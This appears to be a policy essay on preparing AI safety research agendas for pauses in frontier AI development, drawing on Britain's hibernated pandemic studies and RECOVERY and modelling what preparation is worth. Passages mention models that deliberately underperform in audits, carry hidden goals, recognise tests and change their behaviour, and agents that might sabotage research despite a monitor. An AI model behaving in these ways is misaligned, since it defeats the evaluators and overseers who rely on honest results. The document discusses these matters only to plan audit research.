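The framework was less useful for deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that much of it dated from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical. OpenAI worked out its new security requirements in the weeks after the break-in, while the affected work was on hold, and announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A month later, it promised to resume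 training only when it was confident that it had added safeguards, but it did not specify what would make it confident.

Anthropic had more warning because it chose its delay without an emergency. Amodei's four uses, published about two months before the delay began, are the closest thing to a public plan for it. But they are only headings, and don't specify experiments, staff or the results that would justify starting the run. Anthropic has raised its standards for training the next model, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement which findings in January would lead it to wait longer.

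Neither company seems to have had everything ready on the first day, though either may have had detailed plans that it kept private. OpenAI was still setting its requirements after it had stopped, and Anthropic was still moving people at the end of November. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra probably offered the best opportunity for a prepared team. It left OpenAI with a finished model, known faults and no release date to meet, and auditors who already had access, tools and a secure computer could have started work the same day.

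## How pandemic medicine kept studies ready to start

Medical researchers have tried designing studies before an emergency and starting them when it came. From 2012, Britain paid for a set of influenza studies that researchers set up and kept on standby. The next pandemic was COVID-19, not influenza, but researchers still used nearly all of the studies. This is probably the closest tested precedent for a safety research agenda that is ready to start when AI development pauses or slows.

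The idea of keeping studies ready to start came from the 2009 influenza pandemic. British funders approved new studies quickly, but *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) reports that some finished too late to have much immediate effect on patients' care. By contrast, a study funded in 2008, before the virus appeared, was published within weeks of the first British cases.

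Other countries had similar trouble. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that one trial of corticosteroids for critically ill patients began two or three weeks after the peak and enrolled only 26 of the 438 patients it needed. The organisers of a French corticosteroid trial, probably the same one, concluded that they could have started a month earlier, before the peak. According to *Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics*, this would have required the scientific, financial, regulatory and ethical reviews to run at the same time instead of one after another.

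### Studies in hibernation

*Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu* (Whitham, Brittain and colleagues, 2013) describes eight studies that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funded after inviting proposals in 2011. The study teams obtained permissions, arranged how to collect data and ran pilots where they could. They then put the studies into *hibernation*, doing only maintenance until a pandemic began.

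Only one of the eight, called ASAP, was a randomised trial. It would test whether a low dose of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped adults in hospital with pandemic influenza. The team planned to enrol the first patient within four weeks of activation and 2,200 patients during a first wave of about six weeks, so that doctors would have the results before a second wave. The team had approvals for 40 hospitals and a design for cartons that held packs of the drug and a placebo in random order, so a doctor could randomise a patient by taking the next pack.

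Keeping such a trial ready took regular work. *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) lists yearly checks that each hospital was still ready and interested, reviews of contracts and documents, and replacement of drugs that were about to expire. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close the hibernating studies because they had no procedures for research that was not yet collecting data. Another study depended on a record system that family doctors were gradually abandoning, so its team had to add a second system.

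Published accounts don't give a yearly cost for all this, but they do report how long a rehearsal took. Lim and colleagues activated ASAP at one hospital on 15 September 2015, and a junior doctor posing as a patient arrived a month later. Staff dispensed the treatment 23 minutes after learning of the doctor's arrival. However, the supplies had taken 28 days to reach the hospital, which was all four weeks that the plan allowed.

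The rehearsal also revealed problems that nobody had noticed during set-up. The person qualified to release the drug was away, and there was no suitable cover. The stock control system required pharmacists to take every pack out of its carton, which could have upset the random order. The team corrected this and appointed two deputy chief investigators.

The rehearsal cost £1,995, including about £1,019 in one-off costs. At the same rates, rehearsing at all 40 hospitals would cost roughly £40,000. Most of the faults were not specific to one hospital, so Lim and colleagues expected later rehearsals to teach them less about the trial itself. They thought further rehearsals would still help each hospital stay ready.

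### What had to change for COVID-19

By 2020 the portfolio included a ninth study, and researchers had activated eight of the nine by the end of March. The table is based on *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Purpose | Change for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Telephone surveys of public behaviour | Nothing substantial |
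| UKOSS | Data on pregnant women in hospital | Records COVID-19 instead of influenza |
| ISARIC CCP-UK | Standard data and samples from hospital patients | Designed for any new infection |
| RTM | Forecasts of the epidemic | Existing model adapted to predict demand for intensive care |
| FLU-CATs | Tools to help family doctors decide whom to send to hospital | Data from telephone consultations |
| PAINTED | Triage in emergency departments | Covers other respiratory infections and ambulance services |
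| EAVE | Effects of vaccines and drugs, from linked records | More patients, new data and amended permissions |
| ASAP | Trial of dexamethasone | Became part of a larger trial, RECOVERY |
| PIPS | Blood survey of infection | Not activated |

The surveys and data collection needed the fewest changes, because their methods depended little on which virus was spreading. NIHR had also asked the teams in 2018 to adapt their studies to other new infections. Changing a study's scope could still require some of the paperwork that hibernation was supposed to avoid. EAVE's team was still seeking ethical and privacy permissions in spring 2020, while PAINTED, renamed PRIEST, went through an expedited review. PRIEST's data eventually appeared in *Characterisation of 22445 patients attending UK emergency departments with suspected COVID-19 infection*.

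PIPS relied on staff of a national health survey to collect blood samples, and the survey cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing. Simpson and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that PIPS depended on the survey continuing during a pandemic, but nobody had arranged an alternative.

The ninth study used a protocol from ISARIC, an international network for research on severe infections. *Long Covid in adults discharged from UK hospitals after Covid-19* dates the protocol to 2012, but *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and outcomes of COVID-19* dates it to 2009. A World Health Organization committee gave it ethical approval in April 2013, and British researchers activated it on 17 January 2020, 54 days before the organisation declared a pandemic. By the end of March they had enrolled more than 3,250 patients and were sending automated analyses to the government's advisers.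 According to *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19*, researchers in 64 countries had used ISARIC's standard forms to record more than 900,000 patients by June 2022.

Simpson and colleagues conclude that hibernation is an optimal way to prepare. They led these studies and had no similar group of unprepared studies to compare them with. But the early start of the ISARIC study is good evidence that preparation can save time.

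### How RECOVERY started in nine days

RECOVERY, the most influential British trial of the pandemic, tested several possible treatments and did not have a hibernated protocol of its own. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at the University of Oxford finished a draft protocol on 10 March 2020. *COVID-19 clinical trials* reports that writing it took two days. The first patient joined on 19 March.

REF 2021's *RECOVERY Trial*, Oxford's submission to a national assessment of research, reports that the trial had 1,000 patients within 16 days and 10,000 by 14 May. On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, its organisers announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those receiving oxygen. The submission cites an estimate that the finding saved 650,000 lives worldwide by the end of the year, with an uncertainty range of 240,000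 to 1.4 million. The estimate assumes a similar benefit in places with little oxygen.

RECOVERY started faster than ASAP was meant to. If ASAP's team had activated it when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, it would have been due to enrol its first patient by 8 April, when RECOVERY already had more than 1,000. A likely reason is that RECOVERY was open-label, meaning doctors and patients knew who received which drug, so nobody had to make and pack a placebo. Supplying the packs was the slowest step in ASAP's rehearsal. Knowing who received a drug can bias judgements about symptoms, but it matters less when the main outcome is death.

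RECOVERY still benefited from earlier work. Its dexamethasone arm was effectively an adaptation of ASAP, and Horby had helped to run trials in Wuhan in January and February. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to a heart attack trial of the 1980s, whose organisers had kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum. Easy enrolment mattered in 2020 because front-line hospitals had little capacity for research.

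The trial also needed a health service that could act quickly. On 16 March, England's chief medical officer urged every hospital organisation to join RECOVERY, and 176 eventually did. The same day, the health department told all NIHR-funded staff to prioritise national COVID-19 research, according to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*. NIHR's research network then stopped setting up studies that were not on the national list. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* adds that regulators cut approval times from months to days and that the health secretary ordered the release of patient data.

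Horby and Landray could write a protocol in two days because Britain had spent decades building a system that could carry it out. The equivalent for AI would be secure computers, managers who have the authority to move staff, and evaluators who already work inside a developer. Without these, even a detailed research agenda would take weeks to start. This capacity needs steady funding. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control*, NIHR and its partner funded RECOVERY only until March 2024, after which the researchers had to compete for new funding.

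### Trials too small to answer their question

Many researchers elsewhere also started quickly but learned little. PharmTech (2021) reports that Janet Woodcock, who led the US government's work on COVID-19 treatments, said only 5% of more than 400 trials were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer.

Many trials were too small. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* reports a median of 134 planned patients in the treatment arms of randomised trials. If 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter. With 134 in each arm, the chance is about 19%. If the organisers of seven such trials had run one trial together, they could have enrolled enough patients.

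Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, examined 500 trials from the first half of 2020. Of the 194 they could judge on all their criteria, 29.9% were informative, meaning well designed, not redundant and able to recruit on schedule. This standard may be too harsh, since it required double-blinding and RECOVERY would have failed it. But 22.6% of the 500 had serious trouble recruiting, which is hard to excuse when so many people were ill.

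AI evaluators could make the same mistake during a pause. Suppose six teams each run 2,000 tests of a paused model and see no failures. If they agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure and which tasks to sample, they could combine their 12,000 runs and, by the rule of three, get a bound on the failure rate six times tighter than any one team's. If each team used its own definitions, they would have six weak results that they couldn't combine. Auditors looking for hidden goals have more reason to try different methods, but they still need to coordinate so that they don't all start with the same one.

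### The parts of a ready-to-execute agenda

The medical studies suggest what an agenda for an AI pause should contain.

| Part | In the medical studies | In an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Questions ranked by length of pause | A question that one six-week wave could answer | Separate lists for two weeks, eight weeks and six months |
| Access agreements | Approvals and contracts for 40 hospitals | Signed terms for using weights and training data |
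| Reserved computing | Drug supplies and manufacturers | Secure computers with the auditors' tools installed |
| Named staff | Deputies for key people | Lead auditors and deputies, inside and outside the company |
| Tasks for people moved from other teams | Short training and automated analysis | Reading transcripts, building tests, repeating experiments |
| Exit conditions | A fixed main outcome and number of patients | Findings that would end or extend the pause |
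| Rehearsals | A doctor posing as a patient | A drill on an older model with a planted fault |

Ranking the questions matters because a pause may end early. In two weeks, auditors could use prepared tests to see whether a new model has the same faults as earlier ones. In eight weeks, they could look for a hidden goal, and in six months, engineers could attempt several rounds of repair. Longer projects should produce something useful before they finish. RECOVERY's organisers tested several treatments at once and announced each result when it was ready, so doctors learned that hydroxychloroquine didn't work eleven days before they learned that dexamethasone did.

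ASAP's team also knew that the declaration of a pandemic would start the trial. AI pauses have no such signal, and outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI's September pause began on the 20th or the 25th. A research agenda therefore needs its own trigger, such as any decision to hold back a finished model for at least two weeks, and a named person at the company who has to tell the auditors when it occurs.

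An access agreement has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Simpson and colleagues faced a similar problem with blood tests for an unknown virus, and recommended agreeing in advance on access to the first approved test. For AI, the agreement should let auditors train the model, because in the UK audit game, training exposed a deliberately underperforming model that the blue team had wrongly cleared. The agreement should also specify what the auditors may publish.

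Secure computing could take the longest to arrange, as the drug supply did for ASAP. OpenAI's researchers were still waiting in August for engineers to move their work to safer machines. A developer could keep reserved computers in use with ordinary work that it can stop within a day, much as the FLU-CATs team kept its study running at a few medical practices every winter.

Lim and colleagues planned for up to half of the staff to be absent at some point in a pandemic. An AI audit could also be short of staff after an incident, because the people who know the model best may be busy investigating what it did. Their deputies on the audit should therefore come from another team.

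People who move from other teams, like the more than 100 Anthropic was moving to safety projects in November, need work they can learn quickly. ASAP's rehearsal budget allowed only 20 minutes for online training. Newcomers could learn to sort transcripts almost as fast, and two people could read some of the same transcripts to check that they agree.

Exit conditions are harder to write for AI because auditors have no outcome as easy to count as deaths. One possibility is to test the auditors as well as the model. The developer could resume if the auditors find no hidden goal in the new model and have recently caught, say, nine out of ten goals planted in similar models. If they find a hidden goal in the new model, the pause would continue until a second team confirmed that the repair had worked.

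For a rehearsal, the developer could give auditors an older model without warning and record how many days pass before their first experiment. If set-up takes three weeks, even an unlimited number of teams could only just finish the audit in the earlier example within eight weeks, so the company would know to fix its procedures first. It should hold at least one drill during a busy product launch, because a rehearsal on a quiet day would not reproduce the pressure of a real pause. Lim and colleagues saw the same weakness in their exercise and suggested sending many mock patients at once.

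### Where the comparison fails

An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and a later model may have read about the test during training. The coronavirus evolved, but it didn't behave differently in a patient because that patient had joined a trial. The FluTEST team could publish its survey questions for anyone to use, but AI auditors will have to keep many of their tests secret, which makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in them. The auditors can still publish their staffing, access terms and exit conditions.

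Hospitals also couldn't declare the pandemic over, and those that enrolled patients in studies did not lose business to those that refused. An AI developer can end its own pause at any time and has a strong commercial reason to do so. Medical researchers do sometimes compete with each other. Simpson and colleagues describe the research response to the West African Ebola outbreak as late and too competitive, with several studies too small to succeed. Such competition wastes research time, while competition between AI developers can eliminate that time by ending the pause. Exit conditions therefore need to be much firmer for an AI pause than in pandemic medicine, preferably with someone outside the company deciding whether it has met them.

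Finally, AI methods become outdated much faster than medical trial protocols. ASAP's team began work in 2012, and its dexamethasone protocol was still useful in 2020 because human bodies had not changed. Anthropic released two major models 48 days apart in autumn 2026, so a yearly review like ASAP's could miss several generations. Agreements about access, staff and decisions should last longer than particular tests, just as ISARIC's general protocol needed less revision than studies designed around influenza. Auditors will still have to test their tools on each important new model, so an AI agenda will be more expensive to keep current than a hibernated trial.

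## How much preparation is worth paying for?

Keeping an AI research agenda current takes regular work, and the pause may never come. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much time the agenda would save, how likely anyone is to use it, and what else researchers could do with the same hours. A small model helps to show which of these matters most, though its numbers are illustrations and not forecasts.

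### What three weeks are worth

Suppose preparation cuts set-up time from four weeks to one. A six-week pause then leaves five weeks for research instead of two, and a one-year pause leaves 51 instead of 48. The three extra weeks increase research time by 150% in the short pause but only 6% in the long one.

The difference is even larger if the early weeks of research achieve the most. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on how soon people alive today should want superintelligence, assumes they do. Once researchers have the real system, they can study it directly, and they will try the most promising repairs first. In one version of the paper's model, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for about 16 weeks, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

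The paper doesn't include set-up time. If set-up simply postpones this progress, and the risk starts at 20%, the results are as follows.

| Length of pause | Risk without preparation | Risk with preparation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 19.09% | 17.81% | 1.28 points |
| One year | 11.65% | 11.46% | 0.19 points |

The same three weeks reduce the risk nearly seven times as much in the short pause as in the longer one. The rates are assumptions, but it seems reasonable to expect easy discoveries to come early.

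However, some projects produce little until they are finished. The eight-week audit includes five weeks of steps that must be done in order, so auditors who spent the first four weeks of an eight-week pause on set-up couldn't finish it. Even prepared auditors couldn't finish it in a six-week pause, so they would need a smaller question.

### The break-even cost

If twenty researchers each gain three weeks, they gain 60 researcher-weeks. They gain this time only if a suitable pause happens, which has probability p, and if the agenda still fits when it does, which has probability q. Let v be the value of a week of research inside a pause compared with an ordinary week, and B the value of the preparation if no pause comes. Preparation is then worth paying for as long as it costs less than

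60 × p × q × v + B

researcher-weeks. With p = 0.3, q = 0.5 and v = 1, the limit is 9 researcher-weeks plus B. One person could do nine weeks of work in about two months, and the whole team could do it in just over two days. That might be enough to negotiate access to a model and write a short plan, but it wouldn't pay for a large set of new audit tools.

The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions. This table leaves out B.

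| p | q | v = 1 | v = 3 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 9 | 27 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 86.4 | 288 |

The delays of 2026 don't give us a general value for p. A pause counts only if it lasts long enough, leaves researchers a model to study, and happens at a company that will give them access. If researchers can use the same agenda in several pauses, p should be the expected number of suitable pauses, which could be more than one.

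A week of research during a pause could be worth several ordinary weeks if the developer has a finished model and is waiting for the findings before deciding what to do with it. It could be worth less than an ordinary week if the pause stops internal use of frontier models, as OpenAI's did in September, because researchers may lose access to the models they wanted to study.

The calculation also assumes that all twenty researchers would otherwise waste the three weeks. In practice, a few people could arrange access while the rest carried on with ordinary research. If everyone could continue ordinary research during those weeks, each week saved would gain only v − 1. With v = 3, the limit would fall from 27 researcher-weeks to 18, and with v = 1 it would fall to zero. Preparing a large team for a pause therefore makes sense mainly when the team could do clearly more valuable work during the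 pause than it usually does.

### How quickly does an agenda go out of date?

A research agenda can become outdated because the models have changed, researchers have found better methods, or someone has already answered its questions. All of these are more likely when AI improves quickly.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined set of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use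 of AI in its research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Suppose an agenda's chance of still fitting used to halve every year and now halves every six months because models are improving twice as fast. A year-old agenda would have a q of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the limit in the main example would fall from 9 researcher-weeks to 4.5. Agendas may not go out of date at the same rate as models improve, but an agenda that nobody has revised for a year clearly deserves less trust now than it would have when models were improving more slowly.

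Tests of alignment may become outdated especially quickly. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap, so researchers might learn little about this year's model from a test that worked on last year's.

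Plans based on forecasts can also become outdated quickly. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An agenda that used such a forecast to schedule experiments for particular months would already need rewriting.

In a 2014 essay, the Global Priorities Project, which studied how to choose between ways of doing good, argued that people are "nearsighted" about future risks. Specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because researchers might study the wrong problem or lack tools that would make the work easier. The essay was about risks decades away, so the penalty should be smaller for a pause that might come next year. But it may not shrink as much as the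 shorter wait implies, because a year now brings about as much progress as two years did before.

The same essay gave reasons to do other kinds of work early. Training people, building resources with many uses and working out which direction to take all bring benefits for longer if they start sooner. The distinction matters for a research agenda because its parts can have very different values of q.

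Suppose two of the three weeks saved come from arranging access and secure computing in advance, with a q of 0.7, and the other comes from designing tests, with a q of 0.1. The average q is still 0.5 and the total is still 9 researcher-weeks, but access and computing account for 8.4 of them and the tests for only 0.6, or three days of one person's work.

Updating the agenda for every new model would raise q, but the gain might not justify the work. At Anthropic's autumn pace there would be seven or eight major releases a year, and spending one researcher-week on each would use up most of the nine researcher-weeks. Updating the tests as part of ordinary audits would take less extra work, since those audits have to keep up with new models anyway.

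Tests that take months to build, like AISI's hardest hacking test, need an early start even if they may go out of date. The Global Priorities Project also thought that research with many steps in a fixed order might have to begin early, though it was less sure of this than of its other arguments. Examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

### Could AI write the agenda when the pause begins?

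If AI systems can soon plan and run experiments better than people can now, researchers might do better to wait until a pause begins to plan their research. The systems could write an agenda on the first day, with the actual model available to test and the latest methods to choose from.

AI is already good at much of this work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may be poor judges of their own productivity, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But even a much smaller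 gain would make it wasteful to spend weeks writing test code that an agent could produce in an afternoon.

An exercise at METR suggests that writing the code does not take most of the time. Kwa (2026) asked three colleagues to spend two hours pretending they had AI agents able to do tasks that take a person about 200 hours. Most thought they would get through their work three to five times as fast as they did in February 2026. Using the lower figure, Kwa calculated that speed would be proportional to the length of the tasks agents can do, raised to the power 0.39. Doubling that length would therefore make researchers only about 31% faster.

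Kwa then sketched a future project to test whether AI agents that share notes could sabotage research despite a monitor. It would take about 42 days, but agents would work for only about eight hours, not counting the time the tests take to run.

| Stage | Days | Could it happen before a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the project and getting approval | 4 | Yes |
| Waiting for access to an unreleased model, while training public models and checking the tasks | 10 | Yes |
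| Testing the unreleased model and reading the results | 4 | No |
| Writing and internal review | 10 | No |
| Review by the developer before publication | 14 | No, but both sides could agree on a shorter limit |

A team that started this project on the first day of a six-week pause would have its results on day 18 and publish on day 42, as the pause ended. If the team had finished the first two stages beforehand, it would have results on day 4 and could publish on day 28. Access alone would not save the ten days, because the team would still have to train the public models. Faster agents would save a few hours at most.

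These durations are one researcher's guesses. The exercise also gave strong agents only to METR, so everyone else in the scenario, including the developer's reviewers, worked at the speed of early 2026. Kwa expects organisations under competitive pressure to shorten their reviews. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that agents could predict reviewers' objections so that researchers could fix the problems before asking for comments. This would probably make reviews quicker, but researchers would still need the developer to grant access.

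METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, nearly twice as long as a six-week pause. It involved about 15 interviews and extensive help from two employees who knew the subject especially well. METR changed its mind several times about what might limit further progress as it received more detailed information. AI could have helped analyse the data, but somebody at Anthropic had to decide which data to release, and people had to judge what the answers meant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

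In the small model, AI makes little difference to the value of preparation. Suppose agents cut the time for designing tests from a week to a day. Preparing the tests in advance would then save each researcher only one day, and the limit would fall from 9 researcher-weeks to about 8.5. The drop is small because most of the value comes from access and computing, which the agents can't arrange by themselves. The drop would be larger if clever test design were the slowest part of set-up, or if developers let AI systems approve access.

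People should still settle the main questions beforehand. An agent told to "check whether the model is safe" could produce hundreds of experiments, and Kwa's players found that choosing between projects and keeping track of them got harder as execution got faster. A page stating which findings would stop a release would help both the agents and the people who read their results.

### What to prepare first

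Preparation can be worth doing even when p and q are too low to justify it on their own, because it may also have value without a pause, B. Suppose a set of audit tools takes 40 researcher-weeks to build and saves 35 during ordinary audits. The tools' expected benefit in a pause then has to make up only the remaining five. A detailed schedule for a six-week pause has almost no other use, so its expected benefit in a pause has to make up for all the time spent preparing it.

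| Part of the agenda | Use without a pause | When to prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Access terms | Ordinary audits can start sooner | Now |
| Audit tools | Auditors can use them on every new model | Now, with regular updates |
| Exit conditions | Developers can use them to decide on a release | Now |
| Detailed schedules | Very little | When a pause looks likely, with help from AI |
| Reserved staff | None while they wait | Agree on names, but let people keep working |

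Reserving staff is expensive if it means keeping them idle. It is better for their managers to agree to release them from their usual projects at short notice. This agreement costs almost nothing until a pause begins.

Access terms should cover publication as well as data. Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access, but Anthropic could redact anything in the public report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi writes that METR could respond only by disclosing that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This may be a good reason, but auditors and developers would do better to agree on what can stay secret before an audit produces an embarrassing result.

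Some tools could do harm outside a pause. The AI Futures Project wants faster work on lie detectors, which could help governments find secret AI projects, but it also sees disadvantages in them. It wants researchers to develop them openly so that no single government or company could control the technology. B could be negative for a tool like this.

### Would a plan make a pause more likely?

The model so far treats p as fixed, but preparation may change it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what each of its possible futures would need in order to be workable, and how to move from one strategy to another. Tools for checking compliance with an agreement are the clearest example of preparation that might change p. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side's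 auditors could visit. If the United States and China believed this, they would have less reason to reject a slowdown for fear of cheating.

A research agenda probably has a weaker effect. It could help persuade a company that the time would be well spent. Amodei published his four uses for extra time in September, before announcing Anthropic's delay in November. The list may have made the delay more likely, or Amodei may have written it because he already wanted to slow down.

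Even a small effect of preparation on p, the chance of a pause, would matter. In a six-week pause, the twenty researchers would have 100 researcher-weeks if they had a suitable agenda and 40 if they didn't. With a q of 0.5, preparation gives them 70 on average. At a 30% chance of a pause, they can expect 21 researcher-weeks with preparation and 12 without it, a difference of nine, as before. If having a plan raised the chance to 35%, the difference would grow to 12.5. If it lowered the chance to about 17%, the difference would disappear, even before counting the cost of preparing.

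A plan could lower the chance of a pause if it gave developers an excuse to promise safety later. A company might point to its plan when criticized and then never carry it out. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company risks little by making such a promise if it doesn't expect its rivals to agree. Anthropic did later delay a training run on its own, though only by several weeks.

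Hurrying now and pausing later can also make sense, if researchers learn fastest once they have the real system. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that this is often the best strategy for people alive today, and summarises it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the strategy requires the developer to keep its promise to pause.

Suppose, as in the paper's model, that the risk is 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year during ordinary development. Two more years would bring it down to about 18%. A company that skips those two years and pauses for 16 weeks would bring it down to about 14%, but if it skips the pause as well, the risk stays at 20%. Skipping the two years therefore gives a lower expected risk than taking them and never pausing only if the company is more than about 32% likely to keep its promise to pause. The paper's goal is to maximise the length and quality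 of existing people's lives, which sometimes justifies a higher risk to reach the benefits sooner. The paper also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Investors may not be as strong an obstacle to pausing as developers fear. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This suggests that a company can announce a delay without an immediate fall in its share price, although share prices move for many reasons and the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. That would make it easier for a company to take a real pause, but also easier to win praise for a weak one.

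Outsiders can reduce the risk of empty promises by asking developers to carry out parts of the agenda now. They can check whether a company has signed access terms, run a drill and written down what would make it stop. They can also check whether it has cut its ordinary safety testing in the meantime. A funder could pay for the tools and access agreements straight away, and wait until the developer has met these conditions before funding the parts that are useful only in a pause.
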